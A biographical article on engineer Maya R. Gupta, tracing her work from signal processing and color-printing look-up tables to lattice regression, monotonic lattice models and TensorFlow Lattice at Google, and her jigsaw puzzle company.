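# Maya Gupta: career and work in signal processing, lattice models and fair machine learning

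## Education, posts and honors

Maya R. Gupta is an American electrical engineer and machine-learning researcher. She taught at the University of Washington from 2003 and moved to Google Research in about 2012, where she led the Glass Box team, which built machine-learning models that people can understand and control. Much of her work lets model builders impose requirements that the data alone may not enforce. For example, they can require that a better repayment record never hurts a loan applicant, or that a classifier accepts two groups of people at similar rates.

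Researchers still use this work. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), which concerns models whose output can only rise (or only fall) as a chosen input rises, cites three papers that Gupta co-wrote. Citations are weak evidence of influence, but *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) provides somewhat better evidence. It compares a new method with several established ones on data about criminal reoffending, heart disease, loan defaults and other subjects. One of the established methods is the Deep Lattice Network, which Gupta and four colleagues published in 2017.

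### Signals, training and boxes

Gupta's original field is signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts information from measurements such as sounds, radio waves and images. For example, the navy may want to know whether a noise picked up by an underwater microphone came from a whale or a ship. An engineer can collect recordings whose origin is already known and have a computer work out a rule for telling the two apart, instead of trying to write the rule by hand. The computer starts from a formula with adjustable numbers, compares the formula's answers with the correct ones, and changes the numbers to reduce the errors. This process is called training a model, and the model is the resulting formula. In a June 2011 profile by the University of Washington, Gupta said her group wrote recipes that tell computers "how to make good guesses based on data."

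Examples constrain a model's behavior only on the kinds of inputs they cover. On other inputs the model may behave oddly, and if it contains thousands or billions of numbers, nobody can find the odd behavior by reading them. Engineers call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between.

A glass box is a model whose workings people can inspect. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, distinguishes glass box algorithms from explainable ones. Researchers usually call a model a glass box if its design makes it understandable, whereas they apply explanation methods to a black box after training. Gupta's team at Google used the phrase somewhat differently, promising "end-to-end guarantees on the relationship of inputs to outputs" in its summary on Google Research's *Athena* page. With such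 a guarantee, a user may not be able to read every number in the model but knows that raising a certain input will never lower the result. This is less transparency than the word "glass" suggests, but it may be more useful to someone who has to answer for a model's decisions.

### Rice, Stanford and industry

Gupta earned bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and economics from Rice University, according to a biography from the Sloan Film Summit. She earned her master's degree and doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford, where she held a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship.

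Her doctoral adviser was Robert M. Gray. Stanford University's *Graduated PhD Students Supervised by R.M. Gray* (2015) lists 56 students from 1973 to 2015, with Gupta forty-fifth. Most of the theses near the top of the list deal with compression, which means describing a sound or picture in as few bits as possible. Her thesis, "An information theory approach to supervised learning," is dated March 2003. Supervised learning is training on examples that come with the right answers. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message or measurement reduces uncertainty, is also the theory behind compression, so the thesis applied her adviser's tools to a different problem.

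The fullest account of her career up to 2019 is in Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning Seminar Spring 2019* (2018), a notice for a talk by Gupta. According to the notice, she also worked with the statisticians Rob Tibshirani and Richard Olshen at Stanford. She later published a 2006 paper with Gray and Olshen on learning by interpolation, computing a value between known points as a weighted average of those points. She returned to interpolation repeatedly in her later research.

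Before 2003 she also worked for Ricoh's research lab in California, Hewlett Packard's research and development arm, AT&T Labs, and NATO's Undersea Research Center. Her Georgia Tech biography also lists Microsoft, which her Sloan Film Summit biography omits. Neither biography dates these jobs or describes her work in them. However, color printing and underwater sound, natural concerns of a printer company and a naval laboratory, both became major subjects of her university research.

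### The University of Washington

Gupta joined the electrical engineering department in Seattle in 2003 and received its Outstanding Teaching Award in 2007. She won tenure in 2009 and was an associate professor by then or soon after. She also took adjunct appointments in applied mathematics in 2005 and computer science in 2011. She ran the Information Design Lab, and according to Georgia Tech, nine doctoral and seven master's students graduated under her.

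A University of Washington announcement from the time of her presidential award lists three of her group's projects: classifying sonar signals such as whale calls and ship noise, estimating how colors will look on different devices so that computers can correct images automatically, and getting computers to imitate how humans make predictions. Her publications from those years also cover satellite-style images with many color bands, sorting web text by genre, and classifying things based only on how similar they are to each other. In 2010 she and Yihua Chen, a regular co-author, published a long tutorial on the EM algorithm, a standard procedure for fitting a model when part of the relevant data is hidden. The paper that matters most for her later career, published with Eric Garcia in 2009, introduced lattice regression, a way to learn the values in a look-up table from data.

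Several scientists publish under the name Maya Gupta, so the middle initial helps identify her. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 75 conference papers and 25 journal articles under *Maya R. Gupta* between 2000 and 2022. The first, from 2000, is about color halftoning, which prints shades as patterns of dots.

### Two research awards

Both of Gupta's research awards date from 2007. The first was a Young Investigator Award from the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy. Only about 10% of proposals succeed, according to her department's announcement, *Gupta receives Young Investigator Award* (UW ECE, 2007). The program aims to attract promising new faculty to naval research and to support their projects, teaching and careers.

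Her winning proposal was "Joint Deconvolution and Classification." Underwater sound reaches a microphone by several routes, one direct and others reflected off the surface or the seabed, so the recording contains overlapping copies. Deconvolution tries to recover the original sound, and classification identifies its source. Deconvolution only estimates the original, so when it is done first, any error carries over into the classification. A joint method does both at once, so that information about possible sources, such as whales and ships, can help determine which reconstruction is plausible. Gupta published a paper on this with Hyrum Anderson and Yihua Chen in the same year, on signals with "multipath," the engineering term for sound arriving by several routes.

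The second award was the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, which the University of Washington described as the US government's highest honor for early-career researchers. The Office of Naval Research nominated her, and the White House science office made the final choice. The criteria were innovative research relevant to the sponsoring agency's mission, and community service through scientific leadership, education or outreach. Each winner received $1 million in research funding.

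According to the university's announcement, Gupta received this award for developing theory and algorithms for estimation and statistical learning. The reason given in her Georgia Tech biography, written about a decade later, is "classifying uncertain (e.g. random) signals," a special case of that work. The award is for 2007, but the White House ceremony, for 67 researchers, took place on December 19, 2008. The Georgia Tech biography gives 2007 as the year she received it from President George W. Bush. Gupta called the award a reflection of her group's teamwork, "stitching together theory and practice."

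No later research honor appears in the public record. The Georgia Tech biography lists only these two awards, though she had been at Google for about seven years when it was written.

### The move to Google

Sources differ on when Gupta joined Google. The Georgia Tech and Sloan Film Summit biographies both give 2012, and according to the Georgia Tech biography, she left the University of Washington that same year. But Valentino writes in *The Puzzle Maker*, a magazine profile from about 2019, that she returned to the San Francisco Peninsula in 2014 "on a sabbatical to research with Google."

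The earlier date is much more likely. The two biographies may both be based on a text that Gupta supplied, so they may count as only one source. But the June 2011 University of Washington profile is independent of them and was written before she went to Google. According to the profile, she would spend a sabbatical the next year with Google Research's Machine Learning Group, and was a little sad to be leaving her university work for that time. A sabbatical that began in 2011 or 2012 and turned into a permanent job fits all the evidence except the magazine's date. Valentino also gives 2014 as the year Gupta's puzzle company moved to Menlo Park, and may have confused the two moves.

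Gupta was a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google according to the undated Sloan Film Summit biography, and a principal scientist there according to the Georgia Tech notice. Principal is the higher grade at Google, so she presumably held that title later.

It is harder to establish who founded Glass Box and when. Sources from 2017 onward agree that Gupta was in charge of the team. Joho the Blog's *Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning* (2017), live notes on a talk she gave that September, says she "runs" it, and Valentino's profile says she "leads" it. Neither credits her with founding it. The Google Research summary gives the team's purpose as making machine learning "more controllable and interpretable" but names no founder or starting date. The 2017 notes contain the earliest dated use of the name among these sources, but the work is older. In 2015, Gupta and six co-authors released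 a paper on look-up tables that obey monotonicity constraints, the type of model for which the team became known, so some such group was at work by then, whatever its name.

Her most recent papers in the dblp list, which runs to April 2024, date from 2022. One of them, written with Sen Zhao and Erez Louidor, is on a type of model called a global optimization network and appeared that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning. There is no public date or explanation for her departure from Google. The gap in publications does not establish when she left, because people in industrial laboratories can work for years without publishing.

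### Artifact Puzzles

Throughout her time at Google, Gupta also ran Artifact Puzzles, a wooden jigsaw puzzle company she founded in Seattle in 2009, the year she won tenure. She told the University of Washington that she had given up music, languages and hiking to get tenure, and afterwards wanted a hobby too engaging to ignore. She saw laser-cut puzzles in a shop at San Francisco's airport, admired the cutting but disliked the pictures, and decided to buy a laser cutter and make her own. A friend, Maria Berg, soon joined her.

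The company's puzzles depart from the usual grid of knobbed squares. Many contain "whimsies," pieces shaped like recognizable things such as a fish or an owl. When the university's interviewer asked whether the puzzles had anything to do with her engineering, Gupta doubted there was a direct connection, but said that signal processing has its own aesthetics and that the best-engineered systems often have a lot of symmetry.

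In 2011 she expected the business to double "a couple more times" and stay a hobby. Its catalog, at least, grew more than that, from about 60 designs that year to about 300 by the time of Valentino's profile, when the company had ten people, and about 600 by late 2025. The Georgia Tech biography calls it the second largest US maker of wooden jigsaw puzzles but gives no sales figures.

Artifact Puzzles followed Gupta to California in 2014, according to Valentino, or in 2013, according to *Port Townsend puzzle-maker produces wide range*, a late 2025 article in the Peninsula Daily News. The company moved back to Washington State in 2021, to Port Townsend. Gupta's last listed papers came out in 2022, so the move does not by itself mark the end of her research.

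During the COVID-19 pandemic she also started a lending library, the Hoefnagel Puzzle Club, which shares the company's building. Members borrow puzzles by Artifact and more than 100 other makers, and mail each puzzle directly to the next member when they finish it. The Peninsula Daily News describes Gupta as the company's founder and owner and does not mention Google. No research or teaching post after Google appears in the public record.

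## From color printing to lattice regression

Gupta came to look-up tables through color printing. She had worked on color images at Ricoh during her Stanford years. To specify a color, a computer sends a printer three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). Two printers given the same numbers usually produce different colors, because their inks and mechanisms differ. To print a color accurately, software must work out which numbers each printer needs.

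To find this out, engineers print a page of patches from known RGB numbers and measure each patch with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records reflected light. They express the measured colors in Lab, a set of three coordinates in which the distance between two colors roughly matches how different they look. From these pairs of RGB and Lab values, a computer can learn a function that takes a desired Lab color and returns the RGB numbers to send to the printer.

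The function also has to be fast, since an image contains millions of pixels. Many accurate learning methods are too slow because they compare every new input with many training examples. Devices therefore store a look-up table, a grid of colors with the output for each, and interpolate for the colors in between. A printer's table might have 17 grid points along each of its three inputs, or 4,913 in all. The International Color Consortium's *Image technology colour management* (2022) specifies the standard file for such tables, the ICC profile.

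### A table with four corners

Interpolation is easiest to follow with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each run from 0 to 1. The smallest possible table stores one value at each corner of a square. If θ₁₀ stands for the value stored where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and so on, the usual rule is:

f(x₁, x₂) = θ₀₀(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + θ₁₀x₁(1 − x₂) + θ₀₁(1 − x₁)x₂ + θ₁₁x₁x₂

For the input (0.5, 0.25), the calculation goes as follows.

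| Corner | Stored value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.075 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.225 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.050 |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.475 |

The output is 0.475. The lower two corners get more weight because the input lies closer to them. The weighted average of the four corner positions equals the input, (0.5, 0.25).

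Other weights also reproduce the point (0.5, 0.25). The four weights have to satisfy only three conditions (match x₁, match x₂ and add up to 1), so one degree of freedom remains. For instance, weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, in the order of the table, average to the same point but give an output of 0.5. With non-negative weights, the output can be anything from 0.45 to 0.5.

### Choosing weights by maximum entropy

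At Stanford, Gupta worked with her adviser Gray and with Olshen on using the maximum-entropy principle to choose among these weights. The principle selects the most even weights that still reproduce the input. Entropy, −Σ w log w, measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is zero if one corner has all the weight and highest if all corners share it equally. In the example, the usual rule's weights have an entropy of 1.81 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the alternative that ignores a corner. Even weights also help in practice because errors in the stored values tend to cancel when more values enter the average.

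The usual rule always gives the maximum-entropy weights on a grid. If the weights are treated as the probabilities of picking each corner at random, reproducing the input fixes the chance that the first coordinate is 1 (here 0.5) and the chance that the second is 1 (here 0.25), but not the dependence between them. Entropy is highest when the coordinates are independent, so the probability of each corner is a simple product, as in the formula above. Gupta, Gray and Olshen (2006) proved this connection between grid interpolation and maximum entropy in *Nonparametric supervised learning by linear interpolation with maximum entropy*, which gave engineers a theoretical reason for a rule they already used.

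Their method, LIME, also works without a grid. (The acronym now more often refers to an unrelated technique for explaining black-box models.) Gupta, Friedlander and Gray described an early version in *Maximum Entropy Classification Applied to Speech* (2000). To classify a new point, the method takes the training examples near it, finds the maximum-entropy weights that reproduce the point, and picks the class with the most weight. Nearest-neighbor methods usually consider only each example's distance. LIME also uses direction, so a cluster of examples on one side of the point skews the answer less.

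The first test did not show that the maximum-entropy weights helped. The task was to recognize eleven English vowels, with 528 training examples from eight speakers and 462 test examples from seven others. The maximum-entropy classifier got 61% right, matching the best published method in the comparison and beating a nearest-neighbor classifier at 56%. But giving every nearby example the same weight scored 62%. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the comparison may have favored maximum entropy, because the researchers had tuned the neighborhood size for that method. The choice of neighbors evidently mattered more than their weights.

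The 2006 paper proved that LIME's estimates converge on the right answer as the number of examples grows and that they are robust to random noise in the data. It also reported useful results in judging the condition of pipelines.

Meanwhile, Gupta had returned to color. In *Color conversions using maximum entropy estimation* (2001), Gupta and Gray compared maximum entropy with tetrahedral interpolation, a standard technique that uses only four of the eight grid points around a color, and found that maximum entropy could be more accurate. In *Inverting color transforms* (2004), Gupta used LIME to fill in the grid itself from scattered measurements. She also proposed judging a grid by how well it works for its eventual use, an idea that became central to lattice regression.

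LIME cannot extend a trend past the edge of the measurements, because a weighted average with non-negative weights cannot go beyond the values it averages. In *Adaptive Local Linear Regression With Application to Printer Color Management*, Gupta, Garcia and Chin (2008) instead used the measurements near each grid point to fit a flat surface, which can continue a slope. They chose neighbors that surround the grid point where possible, which significantly reduced color errors. The method still estimated each grid value separately.

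### Fitting the whole table at once

Estimating each grid point's value separately ignores the error that interpolation causes between grid points, even when every estimate is exact. Suppose the true function is x² and a table stores only its exact values at x = 0 and x = 1. Interpolation then gives 0.5 at the midpoint, where the true value is 0.25, and is too high everywhere between the two points. Storing −1/6 and 5/6 instead makes both grid points wrong but cuts the mean squared error over the whole interval to a sixth, so the best values to store also depend on the function between the grid points.

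In 2009 Garcia and Gupta, in *Lattice Regression*, turned this observation into a training method. Researchers in mapping and color management had already found ways to adjust a finished table step by step. Garcia and Gupta solved for all the stored values together, so that the interpolated outputs would match the training data. For a table with a single output, their method chooses the values θ that minimize:

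(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + α R(θ) + (γ/m) Σⱼ (θⱼ − gⱼ)²

The sum on the left is the average squared error on the n training examples, where f(xᵢ) is the table's interpolated output and yᵢ is the correct answer. R(θ) is a roughness penalty, the average squared difference between neighboring grid values. Without it, a grid value with no training examples nearby could be anything. The sum on the right pulls each of the m stored values toward gⱼ, the prediction of another model, which helps the table follow the overall trend where data are missing. α sets the strength of the roughness penalty, and γ sets the strength of the trend term.

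Every part of this objective is quadratic in the stored values, so a computer can find the minimum by solving one system of linear equations. Each value interacts only with its near neighbors, which keeps the system manageable. Garcia and Gupta solved tables of about 10,000 grid points in under 20 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, but could not solve tables of about 100,000 points.

They tested the method on an HP inkjet and a Samsung laser printer, training it on 918 printed patches and testing it on 918 new colors. They compared it mainly with Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth surface to data. The errors below are distances in Lab. By a common rule of thumb, people begin to notice a difference at a little over 2.

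| Method | HP mean | HP maximum | Samsung mean | Samsung maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local regression, then table | 3.34 | 14.77 | 4.59 | 14.59 |
| Gaussian process, then table | 2.76 | 11.79 | 4.54 | 15.95 |
| Gaussian process, no table | 2.79 | 11.08 | 4.54 | 17.36 |
| Lattice regression, no trend term | 2.07 | 10.51 | 4.08 | 17.45 |

Lattice regression reduced the mean error by 25% on the HP and 10% on the Samsung, compared with a table filled in by a Gaussian process. But it increased the worst error on the Samsung, which could matter because one badly wrong color may spoil a picture more than many slightly wrong ones.

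More surprisingly, the table beat the Gaussian process used directly, although a table is normally a compromise made for speed. Garcia and Gupta suspected that interpolation limits extreme predictions, and an experiment with Swiss rainfall data supports this. The highest reading at the test sites was 517. The Gaussian process predicted values up to 552, but lattice regression predicted nothing above 521.

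On both printers, the version without the trend term had the lowest mean error, though on the Samsung its lead over the other versions was not statistically significant. The trend term was meant for predictions outside the range of the training data, and the test colors lay mostly within that range, so the experiments did little to test it.

Gupta later used lattice regression outside printing, applying it to sharpening 360-degree images in her 2011 workshop talk, *Efficient Regression for Computational Photography*.

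### The cost of more inputs

Lattice regression suits color because color has only three inputs. The smallest table has two grid points per input, so D inputs require 2ᴰ stored values, which is 8 for three inputs, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. Finer grids grow faster. With 17 points per input, four inputs require 83,521 values.

The usual interpolation rule uses all 2ᴰ corners around an input, so its running time also doubles with each added input. In *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) instead used simplex interpolation, which needs only D + 1 corners. The weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25 in the four-corner example are simplex weights. Simplex interpolation is faster than maximum entropy interpolation but less smooth, and could interpolate a table with twenty inputs in 2 microseconds. It does not reduce storage, which remained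 the main limit when Gupta's Google team began building monotonic lattices for problems with more inputs.

### Other university research

Much of Gupta's other work in Seattle dealt with data that break the usual assumptions of machine learning, such as the assumption that new examples resemble the training examples. This assumption fails when an unknown channel, such as a stretch of water or a room with echoes, distorts a signal. In *Channel-Robust Classifiers*, Anderson, Gupta and colleagues (2011) studied how to classify such signals, a problem close to Gupta's earlier work on joint deconvolution. Gupta also published several papers with Evan Hanusa and David Krout on locating and tracking objects by sonar.

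Most methods also assume that a list of numbers describes each example. Some things are easier to compare than to describe this way. For example, a listener can rate how alike two sounds are. Gupta worked on classification from such similarity ratings with Luca Cazzanti from 2006, and later with Yihua Chen. A 2009 paper by Chen, Gupta and Benjamin Recht dealt with ratings that do not behave like distances or angles between points in space.

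With Santosh Srivastava and Bela Frigyik, Gupta worked on Bayesian estimation, which averages over many plausible models, weighted by probability, instead of relying on the single best fit. This is especially useful when examples are scarce. She and Frigyik later worked with Sergey Feldman on estimating several averages at once. Their work builds on Stein's paradox, the discovery that combining data can reduce the total error even when the quantities are unrelated.

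She also continued to publish with Gray, including a 2008 paper with Deirdre O'Brien, another of his former students, on sorting items into several classes when some mistakes are worse than others. The 2021 revision of Stanford University's list of Gray's students gives Gupta's position as "Didero (formerly University of Washington and Google)," so she had apparently left Google by then, before her last listed papers came out.

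Her 2010 monograph with Chen, *Theory and Use of the EM Algorithm*, is 74 pages long. The algorithm uses the current model to estimate the hidden data, refits the model to those estimates, and repeats both steps until the results converge. Gupta had already used it with Jill Nelson to locate several radio transmitters from the signal strength at a set of receivers. Each receiver measures only the combined power, so the hidden data are the contributions of the individual transmitters.

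## Models that must follow common sense: the Glass Box work

If two used cars differ only in mileage, a pricing model should never give the one with higher mileage a higher price. A model trained on a few noisy sales may do so anyway. Testing can reveal some of these errors, but nobody can test every possible input. Gupta's team at Google found a way to rule out such errors for all inputs by adding monotonicity constraints to lattice regression. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, released in 2015 and published in a journal in 2016, describes the method.

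### Putting the corners in order

The table with four corners stores 0.2 at (0, 0), 0.6 at (1, 0), 0.4 at (0, 1) and 1.0 at (1, 1). As x₁ rises, the slope of the output is:

(1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁)

This is a weighted average of the changes along two edges of the square, here 0.4 and 0.6. The average cannot be negative if neither change is, so the conditions θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁ guarantee that the output never falls as x₁ rises. Both conditions are also necessary, because the output follows one edge alone when x₂ is 0 and the other alone when x₂ is 1. If θ₁₁ drops to 0.3, the second change becomes −0.1, and the output falls as x₁ rises whenever x₂ is above 0.8.

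The same rule works for any number of inputs and for simplex interpolation. With two stored values per input, D monotonic inputs require D × 2ᴰ⁻¹ comparisons between neighboring values, or four for two inputs and 24,576 for twelve. Each comparison is simple, so a computer can enforce them all during training. It adjusts the stored values to reduce the error but prevents any adjustment that would put two neighbors in the wrong order.

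This makes training slower, typically by a factor of ten or more. Gupta, Andrew Cotter and Jan Pfeifer developed a faster method, LightTouch, which checks only a random sample of the constraints at each step and corrects any remaining violations at the end.

### Calibrating each input

With only two grid points per input, the output changes along a straight line as one input rises and the others stay fixed. Many real relationships are curved. For example, an extra 100 meters between two addresses matters more if they are next door than if they are 10 kilometers apart. More grid points would capture the curve but multiply the size of the table.

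Gupta and colleagues instead passed each input through a calibrator, a one-dimensional look-up table that stretches some parts of the input's range and compresses others. They trained the calibrators and the lattice together. If the calibrators for the monotonic inputs never decrease, the whole model keeps its monotonicity guarantee. A calibrator can also turn categories such as countries into numbers, or assign a number to missing data.

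In a test on matching ads to searches, a model with calibrators used 57 learned numbers, while the best lattice without them used 1,024. The smaller model was slightly more accurate, at 78.7% against 78.4%, but not by a statistically significant margin. Training a lattice alone is a convex problem, so a suitable algorithm can find the best solution, but training it jointly with calibrators may not.

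### Tests on Google's products

Earlier methods for learning monotonic models had been tried only on problems with at most a dozen inputs. Gupta and colleagues used data from Google's products to compare lattices with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Random forests are often very accurate but do not guarantee monotonicity.

| Task | Training examples | Inputs | Linear model | Random forest | Monotonic lattice |
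|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same business? | 8,000 | 9 | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Does an ad match a search? | 235,996 | 5 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Should a web page show a certain element? | 20,000 | 16 | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The lattice's lead on the web page task was statistically significant, but the forest's lead on the ad task was not. On the business task, removing the monotonicity constraints significantly reduced the lattice's accuracy, to 81.4%. The constraints evidently stopped the model from fitting noise, which is most useful when examples are few or difficult.

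The largest test was on choosing which video YouTube should suggest next. The team trained a lattice with twelve inputs on 400 million pairs of videos, where users had apparently preferred one video to the other. The constraints made the model about 0.5% less accurate on held-out click data. In live use, however, the constrained models did better on measures of user engagement, though the paper gives no figures.

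The team's explanation was that users can click only on videos the existing system shows them. An unconstrained model fits those videos closely and may give odd results on the rest, but a live system has to rank all of them. If this is right, accuracy on held-out data can understate the value of a constraint, because held-out data are often missing the same kinds of examples as the training data.

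### Ensembles of small lattices

A single lattice becomes impractical at about twenty inputs. *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, a 2016 paper that Gupta co-wrote with Canini, Cotter and others, replaced it with a weighted sum of many small lattices, each using only a few inputs. For one task with 54 inputs, a single lattice would have needed about 18 quadrillion values, while the ensemble of 350 six-input lattices needed 22,400. The sum is monotonic in an input if every lattice that uses that input is monotonic in it and no lattice has a negative weight.

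The difficulty is deciding which inputs should share a lattice. Adding lattices can capture separate effects, but two inputs must be in the same lattice if the effect of one depends on the other. The team's algorithm, Crystals, first trains a four-corner lattice on every pair of inputs and measures how much it twists. In the example above, raising x₁ adds 0.4 along one edge and 0.6 along the opposite edge, so the twist is (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04. A twist of zero means the two effects add up. Crystals then groups inputs so that pairs with a large twist share a lattice.

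On the task with 54 inputs, Crystals was 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points more accurate than random forests. Random forests also needed about ten times as much time and memory to run. On Adult, a public data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, Crystals scored 85.5% and random forests 85.2%.

Another experiment supports the explanation for the YouTube result. The task was again to decide whether to show an element on a web page, and most of the training examples were difficult cases. On similar test cases, Crystals and the forest performed equally well. On a more realistic sample from more countries, Crystals scored 91.15% and the forest 90.51%, a significant difference.

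### Deep lattice networks

Crystals must train a lattice for every pair of inputs, which becomes slow when there are more than about 50. You, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, also written with Gupta, let the computer learn the groupings during training. Their networks alternate three kinds of layers:

- linear layers, which form weighted sums of their inputs
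- calibrators
- ensembles of lattices

A linear layer must use non-negative weights for the monotonic inputs. Every layer then preserves the direction of those inputs, so the whole network does too.

The calibrators between layers are important. Gupta and colleagues proved that if lattices feed directly into other lattices, using the usual interpolation rule and sharing no inputs, the result is equivalent to one large lattice, so stacking them adds no flexibility.

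The table below compares a six-layer network with Crystals and with a min-max network, an older type of monotonic neural network. Results for the rater task are squared errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Inputs (monotonic) | Deep lattice network | Crystals | Min-max network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User intent | 49 (19) | 72.48% | 72.01% | 72.02% |
| Adult income | 90 (4) | 86.08% | 85.87% | 84.63% |
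| Rater score | 10 (10) | 1.2096 | 1.2109 | 1.3447 |
| Usefulness of a result | 9 (9) | 65.26% | 65.13% | 63.65% |

The deep network performed best on every task, but its lead over Crystals was small, at about ten of the 7,919 test examples on the usefulness task. The network was much larger, with 81,601 parameters on the rater task against 1,980 for Crystals. The clearest gain was on user intent, where the team trained the models on US data and tested them on 20 other countries. Outsiders cannot easily check most of these results because only the Adult data are public.

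### Other shapes and TensorFlow Lattice

Common sense can also require diminishing or accelerating returns, and Gupta, Bahri and colleagues showed in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* (2018) that lattices can guarantee these as well as monotonicity. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020) illustrates diminishing returns with a model that recommends coffee shops. Distance should lower a shop's score, but each extra kilometer should matter less than the last. A lattice that stores 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 for shops at 0, 1 and 2 kilometers meets this requirement because the second drop is smaller than the first.

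Another constraint in the coffee shop example is that a shop's average rating should count for more when it comes from many reviews. If x₁ is the rating and x₂ the number of reviews, the four-corner table satisfies this constraint because a better rating adds 0.4 when there are few reviews and 0.6 when there are many.

The team also extended its methods to sets, collections whose size varies and whose order does not matter, such as the words in a search. *Interpretable Set Functions* (2018), by Cotter, Gupta and five others, reported models that were about as accurate as ordinary deep networks and easier to debug. A follow-up on shape constraints for set functions appeared in 2019. In 2020 Gupta, Erez Louidor, Sen Zhao and three others published *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, on requirements that involve several inputs at once, such as the output having a single peak.

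Google released much of this work in TensorFlow Lattice, an open-source library for its machine-learning software TensorFlow. The library includes calibrators, lattices and monotonicity constraints, and the team later added constraints for functions with a single peak. Mahdi Milani Fard, who co-wrote the ensemble paper, wrote an introduction to the library in 2020.

Gupta had several long-term collaborators in this period. Kevin Canini and Pfeifer co-wrote all three of the main papers on monotonic lattices, and Seungil You was the lead author of the paper on deep lattice networks. Cotter was her most frequent co-author, and dblp lists 13 journal and conference papers they wrote together from 2016 to 2020, several of them on fairness.

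### How much a constraint explains

Besides monotonicity, Gupta and colleagues gave two reasons for calling lattices interpretable. Each stored value is the model's output for one combination of inputs, so a person can read it and judge whether it is sensible. Engineers can also compare the tables from before and after retraining to see what changed.

These reasons are good ones for the ad model, whose lattice has 32 values, but much weaker for the YouTube lattice, which has 531,441. In an ensemble, each stored value is only one contribution to a sum. In a deep lattice network, linear layers mix the inputs before they reach a lattice, so its corners no longer stand for combinations that a person could easily name.

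Canini and others on the team proved that an ensemble whose lattices share calibrators is equivalent to a single lattice on all its inputs. They merged 300 lattices with 153,600 values in total into one with 16,384, which made the model about ten times faster. But 16,384 values are still too many to read, and merging is impossible when there are dozens of inputs.

Their main answer was the guarantee, which they said offers "an important sense of control and understanding." The guarantee holds however large the model is, but it explains little about any single prediction. A rejected loan applicant can be sure that a better repayment record would not have lowered the score, but does not learn why the score was low or how much a better record would have helped. In the four-corner table, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds at least 0.4 to the output, but a table in which it added only 0.0001 would satisfy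 the same constraints.

The guarantee also applies only when all other inputs stay the same, which is often unrealistic. A borrower who takes a second job may gain income but lose a long record with one employer, and monotonicity in income does not determine whether the score rises.

A constraint also enforces its designers' beliefs when those beliefs are wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that a very popular video eventually becomes a poor suggestion because most people have seen it, yet their YouTube model could never lower a video's score for being watched more. For the Adult data, the team required predictions to follow the gender wage gap, which apparently means that the model could never rate a woman as more likely to have a high income than an otherwise identical man. That may describe the data accurately, but it would be a troubling rule in a model that made decisions about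 people.

So the case that the larger models are controllable is stronger than the case that they are interpretable. Recent research has mostly pursued the same guarantee with other kinds of model. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, the 2025 paper that used deep lattice networks as a point of comparison, restricts the weights of more conventional neural networks. Seungil You and colleagues had tested a simple network of this kind, and it did worse than lattices on both tasks they tried, with 62.9% accuracy on the usefulness task against 65.3%. The newer research tries to overcome that weakness. The Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in the 2026 paper consist of learned one-dimensional curves, which resemble calibrators. They have no tables with several inputs, so they avoid the exponential growth of a lattice.

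### Finding the best input

Gupta's later papers used shape constraints for new purposes. *Global Optimization Networks* (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 2022) is about finding the input that gives the highest output, such as the product design that will sell best. Searching for the peak of an ordinary neural network trained on past results may be slow, and the peak may be an artifact of noise.

Their model puts a calibrator on each input and then applies a lattice whose constraints give it a single peak at zero. To find the best input, the computer only has to look up which value each calibrator turns into zero, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The constraints in the 2020 paper also ensured a single peak but were stricter than necessary, while the new ones are exact.

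In one test, the team tried to predict the best seller among 27 new jigsaw puzzles from an unnamed company, using the number of pieces and the century of the artwork. The models were trained on only 36 puzzles. The new model picked the actual best seller, and an ordinary neural network picked a puzzle that sold almost as well. But when any design was allowed, the neural network predicted the highest sales for a puzzle with zero pieces, while the new model's top design had 230.

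In another test, on 24,185 wines, the neural network chose the most expensive bottle, at $3,300, which critics had given 88 points out of 100. The new model chose a $375 Italian wine with 97 points.

These are single choices, so luck may have played a large part. A third experiment provides better evidence. The team used each method to choose settings for image classifiers after seeing results for 25 random settings, and repeated this 50 times on each of five data sets. The new method was best or statistically tied for best on all five. On one of them, CIFAR-10, its settings averaged 70.9% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for the neural network's.

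### Predictions that do not contradict each other

Gupta's latest known paper, *Expected Pinball Loss for Quantile Regression and Inverse CDF Estimation* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), appeared too late for the dblp list. It studies models that predict quantiles, such as the time within which 90% of deliveries will arrive. The same four authors had released an early version, *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021), when they were all at Google, so the 2024 date doesn't show that she was still doing research that year.

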